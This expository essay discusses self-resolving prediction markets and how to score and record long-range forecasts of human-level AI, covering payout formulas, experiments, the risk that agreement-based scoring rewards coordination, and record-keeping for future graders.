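A prediction market normally pays out when the event is decided. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that bases payouts on the last trader's forecast instead. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and report their own probability. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The last few traders get a flat fee, because they would otherwise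 have a good chance of swaying the forecast that determines their pay. The other traders gain if they moved the market towards the final forecast and lose if they moved it away.

If a trader moves the market from q₀ to q₁ and the final forecast is r, the payment is proportional to

r ln(q₁/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀))

Suppose Ann raises the probability from 50% to 60%, and each unit is worth $100. She gains about $6 if the market closes at 70% and loses about $6 if it closes at 40%.

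The last trader has seen everyone's forecasts and so should know more than any earlier trader. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is then each trader's best strategy if the others are honest too. The proof assumes that traders are fully rational, start from the same prior beliefs, and each have some independent information. Forecasters of human-level AI mostly read the same surveys and benchmark results, and they start from different beliefs. For example, choosing 1843 instead of 2012 as the start of AI research moves a base-rate forecast by 169 years.

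Experiments on simpler versions, which settle at the closing price, are not very informative. Lehmann describes one from 2020 in which people bet play money on the share of black balls in an urn. The self-settling markets were as accurate as ordinary ones, but so many participants failed the comprehension check that they may not have noticed the difference between the two. In a 2012 experiment with 78 people, three kinds of self-settling market did slightly worse than an ordinary one, and on yes/no questions they did no better than chance.

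### Agreement without truth

The main objection to all these methods is that they reward agreement. In Lehmann's example, two players win a game if they describe a picture the same way. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Rewarding agreement therefore discourages people from revealing the specialist knowledge that makes their answers useful.

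Karger and colleagues' answer is to use large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. But whoever finds it also has to persuade enough teammates to move the median.

For human-level AI, the easiest answer for the two teams to agree on may be a number that everyone already knows. If both teams have read that the 2023 survey's estimate was 2047, each can expect the other to answer with a year close to that. Both would score well even if human-level AI arrived in 2200.

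People learn to exploit such schemes. In one experiment that Lehmann describes, online workers played a simple game that paid them for matching each other's reports. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid better, while workers paid a flat fee were more honest. But cheating was unusually easy in this game, and telling the truth took no effort, whereas an honest forecast of a distant event takes a lot of work.

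Agreement among forecasters can still be useful alongside real outcomes. Lehmann reports a study of two forecasting tournaments that scored forecasts on settled questions against the outcomes, and forecasts on open questions by how close they were to the group's forecast. The combined score was better than past accuracy alone at predicting who would turn out to be skilled, mainly when few questions had been settled. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, also propose reciprocal scoring as a supplement to ordinary scores.

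It might be better to score a 2026 forecast against the view of a skilled panel in 2036, which would have ten more years of evidence, than against that of another team in 2026. A panel in 2046 could then judge the one in 2036, and so on until the event is decided. People's payments wouldn't depend on their own stated opinions, as they would in a chain of short contracts. But a mistake that every panel shared would still go unnoticed until the end.

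### What to write down now

Whatever scoring method people use in the meantime, a stranger will eventually have to grade the forecast from what its author left behind. For the Draft 4 forecast of machines that match 2026 workers, a useful record might look like this:

The forecast record defines the event with the full text of Draft 4, including a definition of "without human help" and examples that would and wouldn't count. The chance that a system passes is 30% by the end of 2056, 46% by 2086, 56% by 2116, 63% by 2146 and 68% by 2176. These probabilities come from the base-rate rule, counting from 1956. If no system has passed by the end of 2086, the chance for 2176 falls to 41%. The milestone is a robot that can clean a house it has never seen, which has a 20% chance of existing by 2036. If it exists by then, the chance for 2176 rises to 80%. If not, it falls to 65%. The record also includes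 dated copies of every source, kept in at least two archives.

Draft 4 can be tested in only five specific years, so it gives only five probabilities. A forecast that people can check at any time should give a probability for each decade, since a median alone doesn't show the spread. Probabilities for many dates also make near misses visible, whereas a forecaster who gave only one date looks simply wrong if the event happens a week later.

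A grader shouldn't treat the decades as separate successes, however, because that counts the same absence three times. If nothing happens for 30 years, Bob's average Brier score for the three decades will be 0.01 and Ann's will be 0.25. That gap exaggerates Bob's lead, because the evidence favours him by only 2.5 to 1.

A forecaster's reasons matter because a forecast can be right by luck. Each team in the Persuasion Tournament had to write down its main arguments. Someone on one team argued that current AI research was a dead end and that "Something better than deep learning will be needed." A later reader can check that claim regardless of when human-level AI arrives. The original wording is worth keeping too. Hadshar found several arguments for earlier AI filed under the heading for later AI, and could correct the labels because the teams' own words were still there.
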